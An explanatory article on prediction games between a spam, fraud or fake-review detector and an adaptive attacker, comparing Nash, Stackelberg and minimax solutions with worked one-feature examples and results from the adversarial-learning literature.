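# Prediction games: equilibria between a model builder and an attacker who chooses the test data, in spam, fraud and fake-review detection

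## What a prediction game is

A prediction game is a mathematical model of a conflict between a defender, who chooses a predictive model such as a spam filter, and an attacker, who chooses or alters the inputs that the model receives in use. Each party has its own losses, which depend on what both of them do. Computer scientists study such games because a filter that works well on last month's spam can fail on next month's, once spammers have rewritten their messages to get past it. Much of the theory comes from a group at the University of Potsdam, which used email as its running example, but the same structure occurs in the detection of card fraud and fake reviews.

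### The assumption that attackers break

Defenders build most filters with supervised learning. They collect past messages, label each one as spam or not spam, and describe it by a list of numbers called features, such as how often a given word occurs. A learning algorithm then finds a rule that predicts the label from the features. The past messages are the training data, and the messages that arrive after the filter is released are the test data. The usual guarantees that such a rule will keep working assume that training and test data come from the same probability distribution.

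*Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer, 2012) starts from cases where somebody has an interest in making the test data differ from the training data. Spammers design message templates to get low spam scores from popular filters, and botnets (networks of hijacked computers) fill in the templates and send them. Card fraudsters adjust how much they charge per transaction and per day, and at what kinds of business, to avoid setting off the card company's alarms. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fraudster who learns that one huge transaction attracts attention and can issue several smaller ones instead. Similarly, if a review site flags accounts that post a burst of five-star ratings within a few hours, a seller of fake reviews can spread the same ratings over several weeks and more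 accounts. The detector then faces data unlike anything in its training sample.

In all of these, the test data depend on the model itself. This can happen without malice. *Prediction Games*, Brückner's doctoral thesis (2012), counts drug resistance among the examples, because the drugs a model recommends affect which resistances bacteria or viruses develop.

A false positive is a legitimate message that the filter blocks, and a false negative is a spam message that it lets through. Precision is the share of blocked messages that are spam, and recall is the share of all spam that the filter blocks. The F-measure, a common single score for filters, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

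A very small change to the inputs can do a lot of damage. Rios Insua and colleagues trained a naive Bayes filter (a standard method that weighs the evidence of each feature separately) on a public spam collection. They then let an attacker add one "good word", common in honest mail and rare in spam, to the spam messages. Accuracy fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. The share of spam that got through rose from 19% to 50%, though that last figure varied widely over the 100 repetitions. The false positive rate did not move, since the attacker left honest mail alone. (The printed value for that rate, 0.68, cannot be right beside an accuracy of 88.6%; 0.068 would fit.)

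### Changing test inputs and corrupting training data

Prediction games deal with evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters the inputs to a finished model rather than its training data. For example, a spammer might misspell the name of a drug to get past a filter. In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts earlier and corrupts the training data so that the defender learns a bad model. A spammer could do this by opening mailboxes at a provider and reporting their own spam as legitimate, which would corrupt the data used to train the next filter. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by the stage of a system's life at which they happen, and lists evasion and poisoning as separate classes.

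This month's evasive spam ends up in next month's training data, so each round of the contest affects the next. Brückner models the contest as a sequence of separate one-shot games. In each round, both players use everything they have observed so far but minimise only that round's costs. His reasons are practical. Spammers rent botnets and want a profit from each campaign, and a card fraudster who took losses now to gain in a later round would run a greater risk of getting caught. A provider cannot let its filter fail today to get a better one later. Strategies for a repeated game would also be hard to evaluate, because researchers would have to play several rounds against real spammers. The model therefore leaves out attackers patient enough to send messages now merely to spoil the next filter.

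### The terms from game theory

A player is a participant with its own interests. An action is an option open to a player. The defender chooses the numbers that define the filter, and the attacker chooses how to rewrite the messages. Each player has a cost function, which assigns a number to every combination of the players' actions, and wants its own number to be low.

A player's cost also depends on the other player's action, so in general no single action is best whatever the other player does. A player has only a best response, which is the action that minimises its cost given the other player's action.

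In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A cautious player can then follow a minimax strategy, choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad. In a general-sum game, gains and losses need not cancel, so an outcome can be good or bad for both players.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing alone; each action is a best response to the other. The concept suits a static game, in which both players commit without seeing the other's move, as in rock-paper-scissors. Write $\theta_d$ for the defender's cost, $\theta_a$ for the attacker's, $w$ for the defender's action and $D'$ for the attacker's. Then $(w^*, D'^*)$ is a Nash equilibrium if

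$$\theta_d(w^*, D'^*) \le \theta_d(w, D'^*) \quad\text{and}\quad \theta_a(w^*, D'^*) \le \theta_a(w^*, D')$$

for every other $w$ and every other $D'$. A game may have no such pair, or several. Several is a real difficulty, as Brückner and colleagues point out: if each player aims at a different equilibrium, the resulting combination can be arbitrarily costly for both.

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action first, and the other, the follower, sees that action before responding. The Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment. To find it, the leader works out the follower's best response to each possible action, then picks the action with the lowest cost to itself after that response. Several responses may be equally good for the follower but not for the leader. *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2011) has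 the leader plan for the most damaging of them.

So far, each player has chosen a single action, which game theorists call a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over actions, from which the player draws at random. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always plays rock loses to an opponent who notices, and only a player who draws the three moves with equal probability leaves nothing to exploit. A review site would use a mixed strategy if it chose at random which of several detectors to run each day. In the Potsdam games, both players use pure strategies, so the defender releases one fixed filter.

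### The two cost functions

Brückner and colleagues use a linear decision function. Each message becomes a vector of features $x$. The defender picks a vector of weights $w$, one weight per feature, and the filter computes the score

$$f_w(x) = w^\top x,$$

that is, each feature times its weight, added up. If the score is positive the filter treats the message as spam (label $y=+1$), and if it is negative, as honest mail ($y=-1$). Their theory allows a further step that first maps the raw message into some richer set of features; here $x$ stands for the result of that step.

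Let $D$ be the training sample, $n$ messages $x_1,\dots,x_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$. Let $D'$ be the same sample after the attacker has turned each $x_i$ into some $x_i'$. The defender's cost is

$$\theta_d(w, D') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{d,i}\,\ell_d\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big) + \rho_d\,\Omega_d(w),$$

and the attacker's cost is

$$\theta_a(w, D') = \sum_{i=1}^n c_{a,i}\,\ell_a\big(f_w(x_i'), y_i\big) + \rho_a\,\Omega_a(D, D').$$

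The two formulas have the same structure. Each $\ell$ is a loss function, which turns a score and a label into a penalty. Brückner and colleagues use smooth losses such as the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yz})$, where $z$ is the score, because they need derivatives for their proofs. These losses approximate the zero-one loss, the obvious choice, which is one for an error and zero for a correct decision.

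The factors $c_{d,i}$ and $c_{a,i}$ are positive weights for how much message $i$ matters to each player, and each player's weights add up to one. An email provider would put more weight on honest messages, because delivering them can be critical to its business, while a missed spam message uses some processing and storage, depending on its size.

The last term in each line is a regulariser, a penalty added to a player's cost. The defender's penalises complexity: $\Omega_d(w) = \tfrac12\|w\|^2$ keeps the weights small, so that the filter does not fit accidents of the sample. The attacker's is the transformation cost, what the attacker pays for changing inputs away from their original form. Brückner and colleagues take the average squared distance between old and new messages,

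$$\Omega_a(D, D') = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12\,\|x_i' - x_i\|^2 .$$

The constants $\rho_d$ and $\rho_a$ set how heavily each regulariser counts. A large $\rho_a$ describes an attacker for whom rewriting is expensive.

Each player wants to minimise its expected loss on future mail, but neither can calculate it because nobody knows the distribution of that mail when the players choose. Both sums therefore run over the messages already on file, altered as they would be if the attacker applied the planned change to them. These sums stand in for the expectations over future messages. Brückner considered modelling the future distribution outright, with the players uncertain about it. He decided against it because the model would become far more complex, and because classifiers built by estimating the whole distribution of the data generally do worse than those that learn only the boundary between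 the classes.

The altered copy $D'$ contains old messages in a new form, whereas the test data are new messages that arrive after both players have committed. Because $D'$ is still a finite sample, only shifted to where the defender expects the mail to go, a filter could overfit it and fail on new mail, so the defender's cost function keeps its regulariser. The rewriting is not a poisoning attack, because the real training sample stays unchanged and the attacker's edits take place only in the defender's calculation.

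### Why honest senders are part of the attacker

In these formulas, the attacker represents all email senders, legitimate and abusive, and so supplies every message. The papers call this player the "data generator".

Brückner justifies the merger by assuming that senders do not compete with one another. A spammer and a bank that mails out statements both want their messages delivered, and neither loses when the other succeeds. Both are worse off when the filter blocks their messages. The factors $c_{a,i}$ represent how much a blocked message hurts each sender, since it may hurt one much more than another.

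With the squared-distance transformation cost, merging the senders into one attacker also doesn't change what they do. Once $w$ is fixed, the attacker's total cost is a sum of $n$ terms, each depending on a single message, so minimising the sum is the same as having $n$ independent senders each minimise their own term. This would no longer hold if senders interfered with each other. For example, a model that merged two sellers of fake reviews promoting rival restaurants would miss their rivalry.

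### Choices the modeller has to make

The formulas leave a good deal open, and a modeller fills the gaps differently for spam than for stolen cards.

The loss function $\ell_a$ represents the attacker's goal. Brückner and colleagues set it to $\ell(z,-1)$, which treats every message as if it were honest, so a high score increases the attacker's loss whatever the true label is. On a spam message, the defender wants a high score and the attacker wants a low one. On an honest message, their loss functions are identical, and both want the message to get through. A filter that blocks honest mail therefore hurts the attacker too, which would make little sense if that player consisted only of spammers.

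The loss above describes only an attacker who wants to get past the filter by passing bad inputs off as good ones. Rios Insua and colleagues also list attackers who want to make a system useless by driving up its errors in general, or to extract information from it.

The modeller must also decide which inputs the attacker can change. In the good-word experiment, only spam changed. The cost functions above allow every $x_i$ to change, so honest senders may also adapt their wording to the filter. Brückner and Scheffer note that where this is unrealistic, the transformation cost can forbid any change to the distribution of non-spam.

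The attacker turns $(x_i, y_i)$ into $(x_i', y_i)$, leaving the label unchanged, so a rewritten advertisement for counterfeit pills is still spam. This assumption is natural for email, where the label depends on what the message is for, but it limits the changes the model can represent. The model cannot represent a spammer who gives up and sends a harmless newsletter, because that changes the label.

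A prediction game also penalizes the attacker for changing the data. Squared distance is a convenient penalty because it is smooth and has a single minimum, but it penalizes large changes disproportionately: shifting a hundred features by 0.1 each incurs the same penalty as shifting one feature by 1. It also treats every feature alike, whereas a real spammer loses almost nothing by adding a stray word but defeats the purpose of the message by deleting the link to the shop. Brückner and colleagues describe the penalty in general terms as depending on how far the attacker distorts the message's "informational payload", which squared distance roughly approximates. A modeller can also replace the penalty with a hard limit, as with the good-word attacker, who can add one word without penalty but cannot add a second.

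The most important choice is whether to treat the attacker's gain as the defender's loss. Much of the earlier work did. It assumed an attacker who does the greatest possible damage, for example by deleting features or moving each data point anywhere within a given box, and it looked for the defender's minimax strategy. Brückner and colleagues object that a fraudster who exploits phished accounts wants to maximise profit, which is not the inverse of an email provider's aim of detecting a high rate of spam with almost no false positives. Their formulas show why one player's gain is not the other's loss. Each player has a penalty that doesn't benefit the other: the attacker's is for rewriting messages, and the defender's is for large weights. The players also weight the messages differently, and their interests agree on honest mail. A defender who plays minimax anyway protects itself against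 moves that would hurt it but that no profit-seeking attacker has reason to make, so its filter may do worse against the attacker it actually faces.

Dropping the worst-case assumption also has a drawback, because the defender now needs to know what the attacker wants. The game of Brückner and colleagues assumes complete information, meaning that both players know both cost functions and all available actions. Rios Insua and colleagues consider this unrealistic in security, where adversaries try to hide this information. The objection is fair. A minimax defender needs to know only its own costs and the limits on what the attacker can do, but a provider in this game that guesses $\rho_a$ or the weights $c_{a,i}$ wrongly will prepare for an attacker whose costs differ from the real attacker's.

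### An example with one message

The whole structure fits into a game with one message and one feature, small enough to solve by hand. A spam message has feature $x = 1$ and label 1. The defender picks a single weight $w$. The attacker replaces $x$ by some number $x'$, and the filter gives the message the score $w x'$. The defender wants the score to be close to the label, 1. The attacker wants it close to 0. Both measure the miss by its square, and the costs are

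$$\text{attacker:}\quad (w x')^2 + \gamma\,(x'-1)^2, \qquad\qquad \text{defender:}\quad (w x' - 1)^2 + \rho\, w^2,$$

with $\gamma>0$ and $\rho>0$. The constant $\gamma$ is the price of changing the message and plays the part of $\rho_a$. The constant $\rho$ is the weight of the defender's regulariser.

The game is not zero-sum, because the attacker's cost can rise without the defender's falling. When $w=0$, the filter ignores the feature, so the defender's cost is 1 whatever the attacker does, but the attacker's cost still grows as $x'$ moves away from 1.

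To find the attacker's best response, hold $w$ fixed and differentiate the attacker's cost with respect to $x'$:

$$2w^2x' + 2\gamma(x'-1) = 0 .$$

Collecting the terms in $x'$ gives $(w^2+\gamma)\,x' = \gamma$, and so

$$x' = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + w^2}.$$

The second derivative, $2(w^2+\gamma)$, is positive, so this is the only minimum. If the filter ignores the feature, the attacker leaves the message as it is. The more weight the filter puts on the feature, the closer the attacker moves it to zero, while a larger penalty $\gamma$ makes the attacker change it less. The attacker never reaches $x'=0$, because near zero the gain from lowering the score further is smaller than the added penalty for changing the message.

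Suppose $\rho=1$, $\gamma=\tfrac14$, and the defender trusts the training data, expecting $x'$ to stay at 1. The defender minimises $(w-1)^2+w^2$ and chooses $w=\tfrac12$, expecting a score of $\tfrac12$ and a cost of $\tfrac12$. The attacker responds with $x'=\tfrac12$, which lowers the score to $\tfrac14$ and raises the defender's cost to $\tfrac{13}{16}$. The attacker's cost is $\tfrac18$, compared with $\tfrac14$ if the message had stayed unaltered. Raising the weight does not help the defender. At $w=1$, the attacker responds with $x'=\tfrac15$, and the score falls further, to $\tfrac15$.

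The same calculation works with many features. Brückner and Scheffer show that, when changes are penalized by squared distance, the attacker's best response moves each message along the weight vector, $x_i' = x_i + \tau_i w$. The magnitude of $\tau_i$ is larger when the penalty for change is smaller, when the message matters more to the attacker, and when the attacker's loss is steeper at the message's final score. In the one-message game $\tau = -w/(\gamma+w^2)$, which gives the formula above.

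That formula describes an attacker who knows $w$ or has predicted it correctly. The defender's best choice of $w$ also depends on whether the attacker sees the filter before rewriting the message.

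## Choosing who moves first

The order of play in a prediction game depends more on what each player knows when it commits than on when it acts. A spammer who writes a template a month after the provider released its filter still counts as moving simultaneously if the spammer has learned nothing about the filter. If the same spammer can open an account with the provider, send itself test messages and see which ones arrive, the defender has in effect moved first. The best filter depends on the order of play, even when both players' cost functions stay the same.

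### Minimax play

A defender can avoid choosing who moves first by playing minimax, which guarantees a limit on its loss whatever the attacker knows or wants. Brückner and colleagues accept minimax as the right choice when the attacker's gain is exactly the defender's loss.

Guarding against the worst case can produce a poor filter when the attacker wants profit. Suppose the attacker in the one-message game can move the feature anywhere between 0 and 1. Whatever the weight, the attacker can choose $x'=0$, which brings the score to zero and the defender's loss to $1+\rho w^2$. The worst-case loss therefore exceeds 1 for any nonzero weight, so the minimax weight is zero. The resulting filter ignores its only feature and has a loss of 1. But an attacker minimizing its own loss would never move the feature all the way to zero. In *Adversarial Data Mining*, Kantarcioglu and Xi likewise call minimax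 solutions too pessimistic because they leave out the adversary's utility and motives.

### Simultaneous moves

If the attacker cannot see the filter, the natural solution is the Nash equilibrium. Brückner and colleagues list four conditions that must hold before a rational attacker would play it: both players commit without seeing the other's move, both know all available actions and both cost functions, each tries to minimize its own cost, and the game has exactly one Nash equilibrium. Each player can then predict that the other will play its equilibrium action, and the best response is to play its own.

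Brückner and Scheffer warn that if the defender plays its equilibrium filter and the attacker does something else, both may do arbitrarily badly. An attacker who can probe the filter violates the condition that both sides move simultaneously, and the defender may then be ill-advised to play a Nash equilibrium strategy at all.

The best argument for simultaneous play is that defenders keep secrets. Brückner and colleagues point out that neither email providers nor card companies publish full documentation of their security measures. Whether a simultaneous game has a unique equilibrium depends on the loss functions, the cost factors and the regularisers, and some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a small example in which a defender decides whether to monitor a network and an attacker decides whether to attack it. Monitoring is wasted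 if it keeps the attacker away, but the attacker attacks if the defender stops monitoring. Only a pair of mixed strategies is stable.

### Defender first

Brückner and Scheffer doubt that spammers know nothing about the filter. They write that, in practice, a spam sender may follow rules of thumb drawn from past experience and from experiments with the filter. They therefore use a Stackelberg game, in which the defender moves first and the attacker sees the whole filter before responding.

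Letting the defender move first removes the need for a unique equilibrium. In a simultaneous game with two equilibria, each player has to guess which one the other is aiming at. An attacker who moves second and can read the filter doesn't have to guess, and solves an ordinary optimisation problem instead. The defender still needs to know the attacker's costs and still relies on the attacker to minimise them.

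Brückner and colleagues say that assuming the attacker has full information is usually a pessimistic approximation of reality. It means the attacker sees the filter, but that need not increase the defender's loss. If the attacker has a single best response to every filter, a defender who moves first can commit to its Nash filter, and the attacker will respond with its own Nash action. With its best commitment, the defender therefore loses at most as much as in a Nash equilibrium. The danger is that the defender chooses a filter expecting the attacker to see it, and the attacker doesn't. The one-message game is small enough to calculate the resulting loss.

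### The one-message game solved

Set $\rho=\gamma=1$. The attacker's best response to a weight $w$ becomes $x' = 1/(1+w^2)$. To find the defender's best response to a fixed $x'$, differentiate $(wx'-1)^2+w^2$ with respect to $w$:

$$2x'(wx'-1)+2w=0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad w=\frac{x'}{1+x'^2}.$$

A defender who ignores the attacker puts $x'=1$ into this formula and gets $w=0.5$, expecting a cost of 0.5. The attacker responds with $x'=1/1.25=0.8$. The score is then 0.4, and the defender's actual cost is $0.6^2+0.5^2=0.610$.

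In a Nash equilibrium both best-response formulas hold at once. Substituting the attacker's into the defender's and clearing fractions gives

$$w^5+2w^3-w^2+2w-1=0 .$$

The left side has derivative $5w^4+6w^2-2w+2$, which is positive for every $w$, so the equation has exactly one real solution, $w\approx0.489$. At this solution, $x'\approx0.807$ and the defender's cost is about 0.605.

A defender who leads substitutes the attacker's response into its own cost before minimising:

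$$J(w)=\left(\frac{w}{1+w^2}-1\right)^2+w^2 .$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $w(1+w^2)^3=(1-w+w^2)(1-w^2)$, whose solution is $w\approx0.404$. The attacker responds with $x'\approx0.860$, and the defender's cost falls to 0.589.

The leader chooses a smaller weight than the Nash defender because it accounts for the effect of $w$ on the attacker's choice of $x'$, which the Nash defender treats as fixed. At the Nash point, a small change in $w$ would barely affect the defender's loss if $x'$ stayed the same. But $x'$ falls by about 0.64 per unit of added weight, since $dx'/dw=-2w/(1+w^2)^2$, and each unit of that fall raises the loss by $2w(1-wx')\approx0.59$. Through $x'$, added weight therefore raises the loss by about 0.38 per unit, so reducing the weight by 0.01 lowers the loss by roughly 0.004. The leader keeps reducing the weight until the harm from a lower score cancels this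 reduction in loss. If the attacker could not change the feature, the effect through $x'$ would be zero and the leader would choose 0.5, as any other defender would.

The leader's filter lowers the spam's score from 0.395 to 0.347. This adds about 0.060 to the defender's cost, but the smaller weight reduces the regulariser by about 0.076. The cut in weight lowers the total cost only because the attacker rewrites less when facing a weaker filter. If the attacker had kept $x'$ at 0.807, the same cut would have raised the total.

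The table compares an attacker who sees the filter with one who cannot see it and plays the Nash action, $x'=0.807$.

| Defender's weight | $x'$ if the attacker sees the filter | Defender's cost | Attacker's cost | Defender's cost if the attacker cannot see the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 (ignores the attacker) | 0.800 | 0.610 | 0.200 | 0.606 |
| 0.489 (Nash) | 0.807 | 0.605 | 0.193 | 0.605 |
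| 0.404 (Stackelberg) | 0.860 | 0.589 | 0.140 | 0.617 |

The Stackelberg weight is the best of the three when the attacker can see the defender's weight and the worst when it can't. The Nash weight gives the same loss in both cases. These differences are small, but they grow when rewriting takes little effort. With $\gamma=\tfrac14$, a defender who ignores the attacker has a loss of 0.81, while one who commits to a weight of about 0.29 has a loss of 0.70.

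### Attacker first

Some researchers instead have the attacker move first. Liu and Chawla did this in a 2009 game, as did Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries* (2010). In Kantarcıoğlu and Xi's account of the 2010 model, the attacker applies a transformation to the bad objects, and the defender observes the change before fitting its rule. The attacker chooses its transformation by calculating, for each one, the profit from objects that would get past the best possible defence against it, and taking the one with the highest profit.

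Brückner and Scheffer object that an attacker who moves first reveals how future data will differ before the defender has to choose a model, which contradicts the idea of building a model against an adversary. The task also becomes trivial, since the defender only has to fit a model to data it can already see.

An easy task does not mean a good result, however. In the one-message game, an attacker who leads knows that the defender will respond with $w=x'/(1+x'^2)$, so it minimises

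$$\left(\frac{x'^2}{1+x'^2}\right)^2+(x'-1)^2 .$$

The minimum is at $x'\approx0.773$. The defender responds with a weight of 0.484, and its loss is 0.626, higher than that of the defender who ignored the attacker. The attacker rewrites more than in the Nash equilibrium because it knows that the defender will put less weight on a spoiled feature.

The objection holds for a provider that must release a filter before the next campaign arrives, but it is weaker where the attacker's move is harder to undo than the defender's. A seller of fake reviews has to leave them up for weeks, while the site can rerun an improved detector on them at any time. Kantarcioglu and Xi say that the attacker does move first in many applications. They also read the equilibrium as a measure of long-term performance, a point where neither side wants to change, but the attacker-first solution lasts only while the attacker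 cannot revise its move. In the example, once the defender has settled on 0.484, the attacker would rather move its feature back to 0.810.

The model is used to choose which attributes of an object a detector should measure. One example compares three attributes that each average 1 for legitimate objects but average 3, 3.5 and 4 for attacks, with the same spread throughout. Before the attacker responds, the error rates work out to about 16%, 11% and 7%, so the third attribute separates attacks from legitimate objects best. But the attacker can change the third attribute without penalty, while changing the second carries a moderate penalty and changing the first carries a heavy one for each unit of change. At equilibrium the error rates are 16%, 13% and 23%. The second attribute is the best choice because it starts with a fairly wide gap and the penalty discourages the attacker from closing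 it.

### A single round of reply

In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) let each side move once instead of solving for an equilibrium. The defender trains a naive Bayes filter on mail the attacker has not altered, the attacker finds the best way to evade that filter, and the defender then builds a new filter against that attack. They considered Nash equilibria intractable to compute in general for this problem, and they thought it highly unrealistic to assume that a spammer plays optimally.

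Naive Bayes makes the attacker's problem manageable because the filter's score is a sum with one term per feature. Each change to a message has a cost and lowers the score by a known amount. The attacker looks for the cheapest set of changes that brings the score below the threshold, and makes them if they cost less than a delivered message is worth.

The defender can run the same calculation. When a message $x'$ arrives, it asks which original spam messages the attacker would have turned into $x'$, and adds up their probabilities:

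$$P_A(x'\mid\text{spam})=\sum_{x\,:\,A(x)=x'}P(x\mid\text{spam}),$$

where $A(x)$ is the attacker's rewritten version of $x$. A message that looks innocent but lies just where disguised spam would end up becomes suspect. A message that looks like undisguised spam becomes less suspect, because a competent spammer would have disguised it.

Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages received by the list. In the setting where blocking a legitimate message counted ten times as much as missing a spam message, the ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 unaltered spam messages. An attacker who could add up to 20 words got all 481 through. The adversary-aware filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate messages, while the ordinary filter had blocked two. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed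 408 of those spam messages, and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

The aware filter reduced missed messages from 481 to 93, but it knew the attacker's prices and procedure exactly, and the attacker believed it was facing the ordinary filter. The figures therefore measure the benefit of forecasting the attack correctly, not how the filter would perform against a spammer who had read the paper. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek criticised a second assumption as unrealistic, that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier.

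Dalvi and colleagues also ran the contest for more rounds, with the attacker adding words. The aware filter remained much better than plain naive Bayes, but the two sides never reached an equilibrium, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels. The spammers add words typical of honest mail until those words become common in spam and the retrained filter stops treating them as evidence of honest mail. The spammers then drop them, the words become evidence of honest mail again, and the cycle restarts.

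### Retraining and performative prediction

Most providers respond to new spam by retraining on it. In the one-message game, this means the defender repeatedly plays its best response to the latest $x'$, and the attacker responds to each new filter. Starting from 0.5, the weight moves to 0.488 and then to 0.489, where it stays. This is the Nash equilibrium, so further retraining won't lower the weight to 0.404.

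Researchers study this process under the name of performative prediction, which covers any model whose release changes the data it has to predict. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the field, which began with a paper by Perdomo and colleagues in 2020. Let $\mathcal D(w)$ be the distribution of data that follows the release of model $w$, and let $\text{Risk}(w,\mathcal D)$ be the expected loss of $w$ on data from $\mathcal D$. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it brings about, and performatively optimal if no other model would do better on the data that *that* model would bring about:

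$$w_S=\arg\min_w \text{Risk}\big(w,\mathcal D(w_S)\big),\qquad w_O=\arg\min_w \text{Risk}\big(w,\mathcal D(w)\big).$$

In the formula for $w_S$, the data stay fixed while the defender compares models, whereas in the formula for $w_O$ the data change with each candidate model. If the data change because an attacker best-responds to the model, a stable point is a Nash equilibrium and an optimal point is the defender's Stackelberg commitment (counting the regulariser as part of the loss).

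In an appendix on Stackelberg games, Kehrenberg and colleagues call the leader's best action, together with the follower's response, a Nash equilibrium, and they equate it with performative optimality. This does not hold in general under their own definitions, since they note earlier that an optimal point need not be stable. In the example, with $x'$ held at 0.860, the defender could lower its cost from 0.589 to 0.575 by raising its weight from 0.404 to 0.494, so it has a reason to deviate. The statement is true only if the follower's strategy is a complete rule for responding to every possible filter. The leader then gains nothing by deviating, because the follower would change the data in response. Brückner and Scheffer call this a subgame perfect equilibrium, which extends the Nash concept to games with moves in sequence.

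Treating performative prediction as a game also requires a second player with its own objective, and some cases don't have one. For example, when a navigation system recommends a road and so many drivers take it that it jams, nobody is attacking the system.

A defender needs to know less to find a stable point than an optimal one. If the loss is sufficiently convex and the data respond smoothly enough to the model, repeated retraining leads to a stable point, so the defender can reach the Nash outcome without specifying the attacker's costs. This guarantee would not cover the word-adding spammers of 2004, who switched abruptly from one list of words to another. To find the optimal point, the defender must know how the data would respond to filters it has never released. A stable point is also easier to verify, because the defender only has to check that retraining leaves the model unchanged,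 rather than compare the model with every other one.

### When a richer model class hurts

In ordinary machine learning with unlimited data, a defender loses nothing by choosing from a larger set of models, since it can still pick any model from the smaller set. Handina and Mazumdar (2024), in *Understanding Model Selection for Learning in Strategic Environments*, show that a larger set can leave the defender worse off at a Nash equilibrium. They compare the effect to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes traffic worse for everyone.

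Their theorem covers games with smooth, convex cost functions and a single Nash equilibrium, where the attacker's response depends on the defender's model. It applies when the equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, meaning that another pair of actions would lower the defender's cost without raising the attacker's. The defender can then always get a strictly lower cost at a new equilibrium by ruling out part of its own model class.

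The one-message game does not satisfy the convexity condition over all weights, but the effect occurs there too. The Nash equilibrium is not Pareto optimal, since the Stackelberg pair gives both players a lower loss (0.589 against 0.605 for the defender, 0.140 against 0.193 for the attacker). Suppose both players still move simultaneously, but the defender can only build filters with weights up to 0.404 and the attacker knows it. The defender would prefer a larger weight, so it chooses the maximum. The attacker anticipates this and plays 0.860, and the defender's loss is 0.589. The limit gives the defender the advantage of moving first without revealing the filter, but only if the attacker knows about the limit. If the attacker expects the usual weight of 0.489, the defender's loss is 0.617.

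Handina and Mazumdar find that extra models can also hurt a defender who follows, but never one who leads, because a leader with a larger class can still commit to any model in the smaller one. The theorem does not apply to zero-sum games, where one player can gain only at the other's expense and so every outcome is Pareto optimal.

A good restriction can still be hard to find, because the theorem's proof constructs one from the attacker's loss function, which the defender may not know. In a 50-state game that Handina and Mazumdar simulated, the learner's reward generally rose as they narrowed its options, but at one setting it rose and fell so irregularly that a simple search could easily have settled on the wrong restriction. Kantarcioglu and Xi face the same kind of decision in choosing attributes. They propose computing the equilibrium for each candidate set, or adding or removing attributes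 step by step. Either way, the defender must solve a new game for every set it considers.

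## Finding a Nash equilibrium and checking that it is the only one

When the attacker cannot see the filter, the defender's natural choice is its part of a Nash equilibrium, provided the game has exactly one. In the one-message game with $\rho=\gamma=1$, a single equation was enough to check both existence and uniqueness. Checking them for a filter with many thousands of features requires a general theorem. Removing the defender's regulariser from the one-message game shows what can go wrong.

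### The one-message game without a regulariser

With $\rho=0$ the defender's cost is $(wx'-1)^2$. Against any nonzero $x'$ the defender can bring this cost down to zero by choosing $w=1/x'$. The attacker's best response is still $x'=\gamma/(\gamma+w^2)$. In an equilibrium both formulas hold, so $1/w=\gamma/(\gamma+w^2)$, which gives

$$w^2-\gamma w+\gamma=0,\qquad w=\frac{\gamma\pm\sqrt{\gamma^2-4\gamma}}{2}.$$

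When $\gamma<4$, the number under the root is negative, and the game has no equilibrium in pure strategies. The attacker's response holds the score to $\gamma w/(\gamma+w^2)$, which is at most $\tfrac12\sqrt\gamma$ for any weight. For these $\gamma$, that maximum is below the score of 1 that the defender wants, so the defender always has a reason to raise the weight. With $\gamma=1$, a defender who starts at $w=1$ and keeps retraining raises the weight to 2, 5, 26 and then 677, while the attacker shrinks the feature towards zero.

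At $\gamma=4$ there is exactly one equilibrium, $w=2$ and $x'=0.5$. Above 4 there are two. At $\gamma=6.25$ they are $(w,x')=(1.25,\,0.8)$ and $(5,\,0.2)$. The score is 1 at both, so the defender's loss is 0 at both and the defender has no reason to prefer either. If the defender aims for the second equilibrium and plays $w=5$, while the attacker aims for the first and plays $x'=0.8$, the score is 4 and the defender's loss is 9. The attacker's cost is 16.25, compared with 1.25 at the first equilibrium and 5 at the second.

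The attacker prefers $(1.25,\,0.8)$ and the defender is indifferent, so in this game it seems fair to guess that both will settle there. That guess assumes a rule for how players choose between equilibria, which the definition of a Nash equilibrium does not include.

With any positive regulariser $\rho$, however small, the game has at least one equilibrium, whatever the value of $\gamma$. But it may still have several. At $\gamma=6.25$ and $\rho=0.002$ there are three, with weights of about 1.24, 5.6 and 11.2. At $\rho=0.004$ only the equilibrium with the smallest weight remains.

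### When an equilibrium exists

Brückner and colleagues prove that a prediction game has at least one Nash equilibrium under these conditions:

- Both loss functions are convex in the score (their graphs curve upwards or run straight, never downwards) and have continuous second derivatives.
- Both regularisers are strongly convex, meaning that their curvature never drops below some fixed positive number, and they too have continuous second derivatives.
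- Each player's set of possible actions is non-empty, closed, bounded and convex. A convex set contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

Brückner illustrates the idea behind such results with a game in which each player chooses a number between 0 and 1. He plots one player's action on the horizontal axis and the other's on the vertical axis, and draws each player's best response as a curve. One curve runs without a break from the left side of the square to the right, and the other runs without a break from the bottom to the top, so they must cross somewhere, and each crossing is an equilibrium. In his example they cross three times, and one of the three equilibria is worse for both players than another.

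The argument does not apply to the game with $\rho=0$ and $\gamma<4$ because the weight is unbounded. If the defender could not set $w$ above 10, then with $\gamma=1$ an equilibrium would exist at $w=10$ and $x'=1/101$, although the defender would still prefer a larger weight. This equilibrium would exist only because of the limit, and a different limit would produce a different filter.

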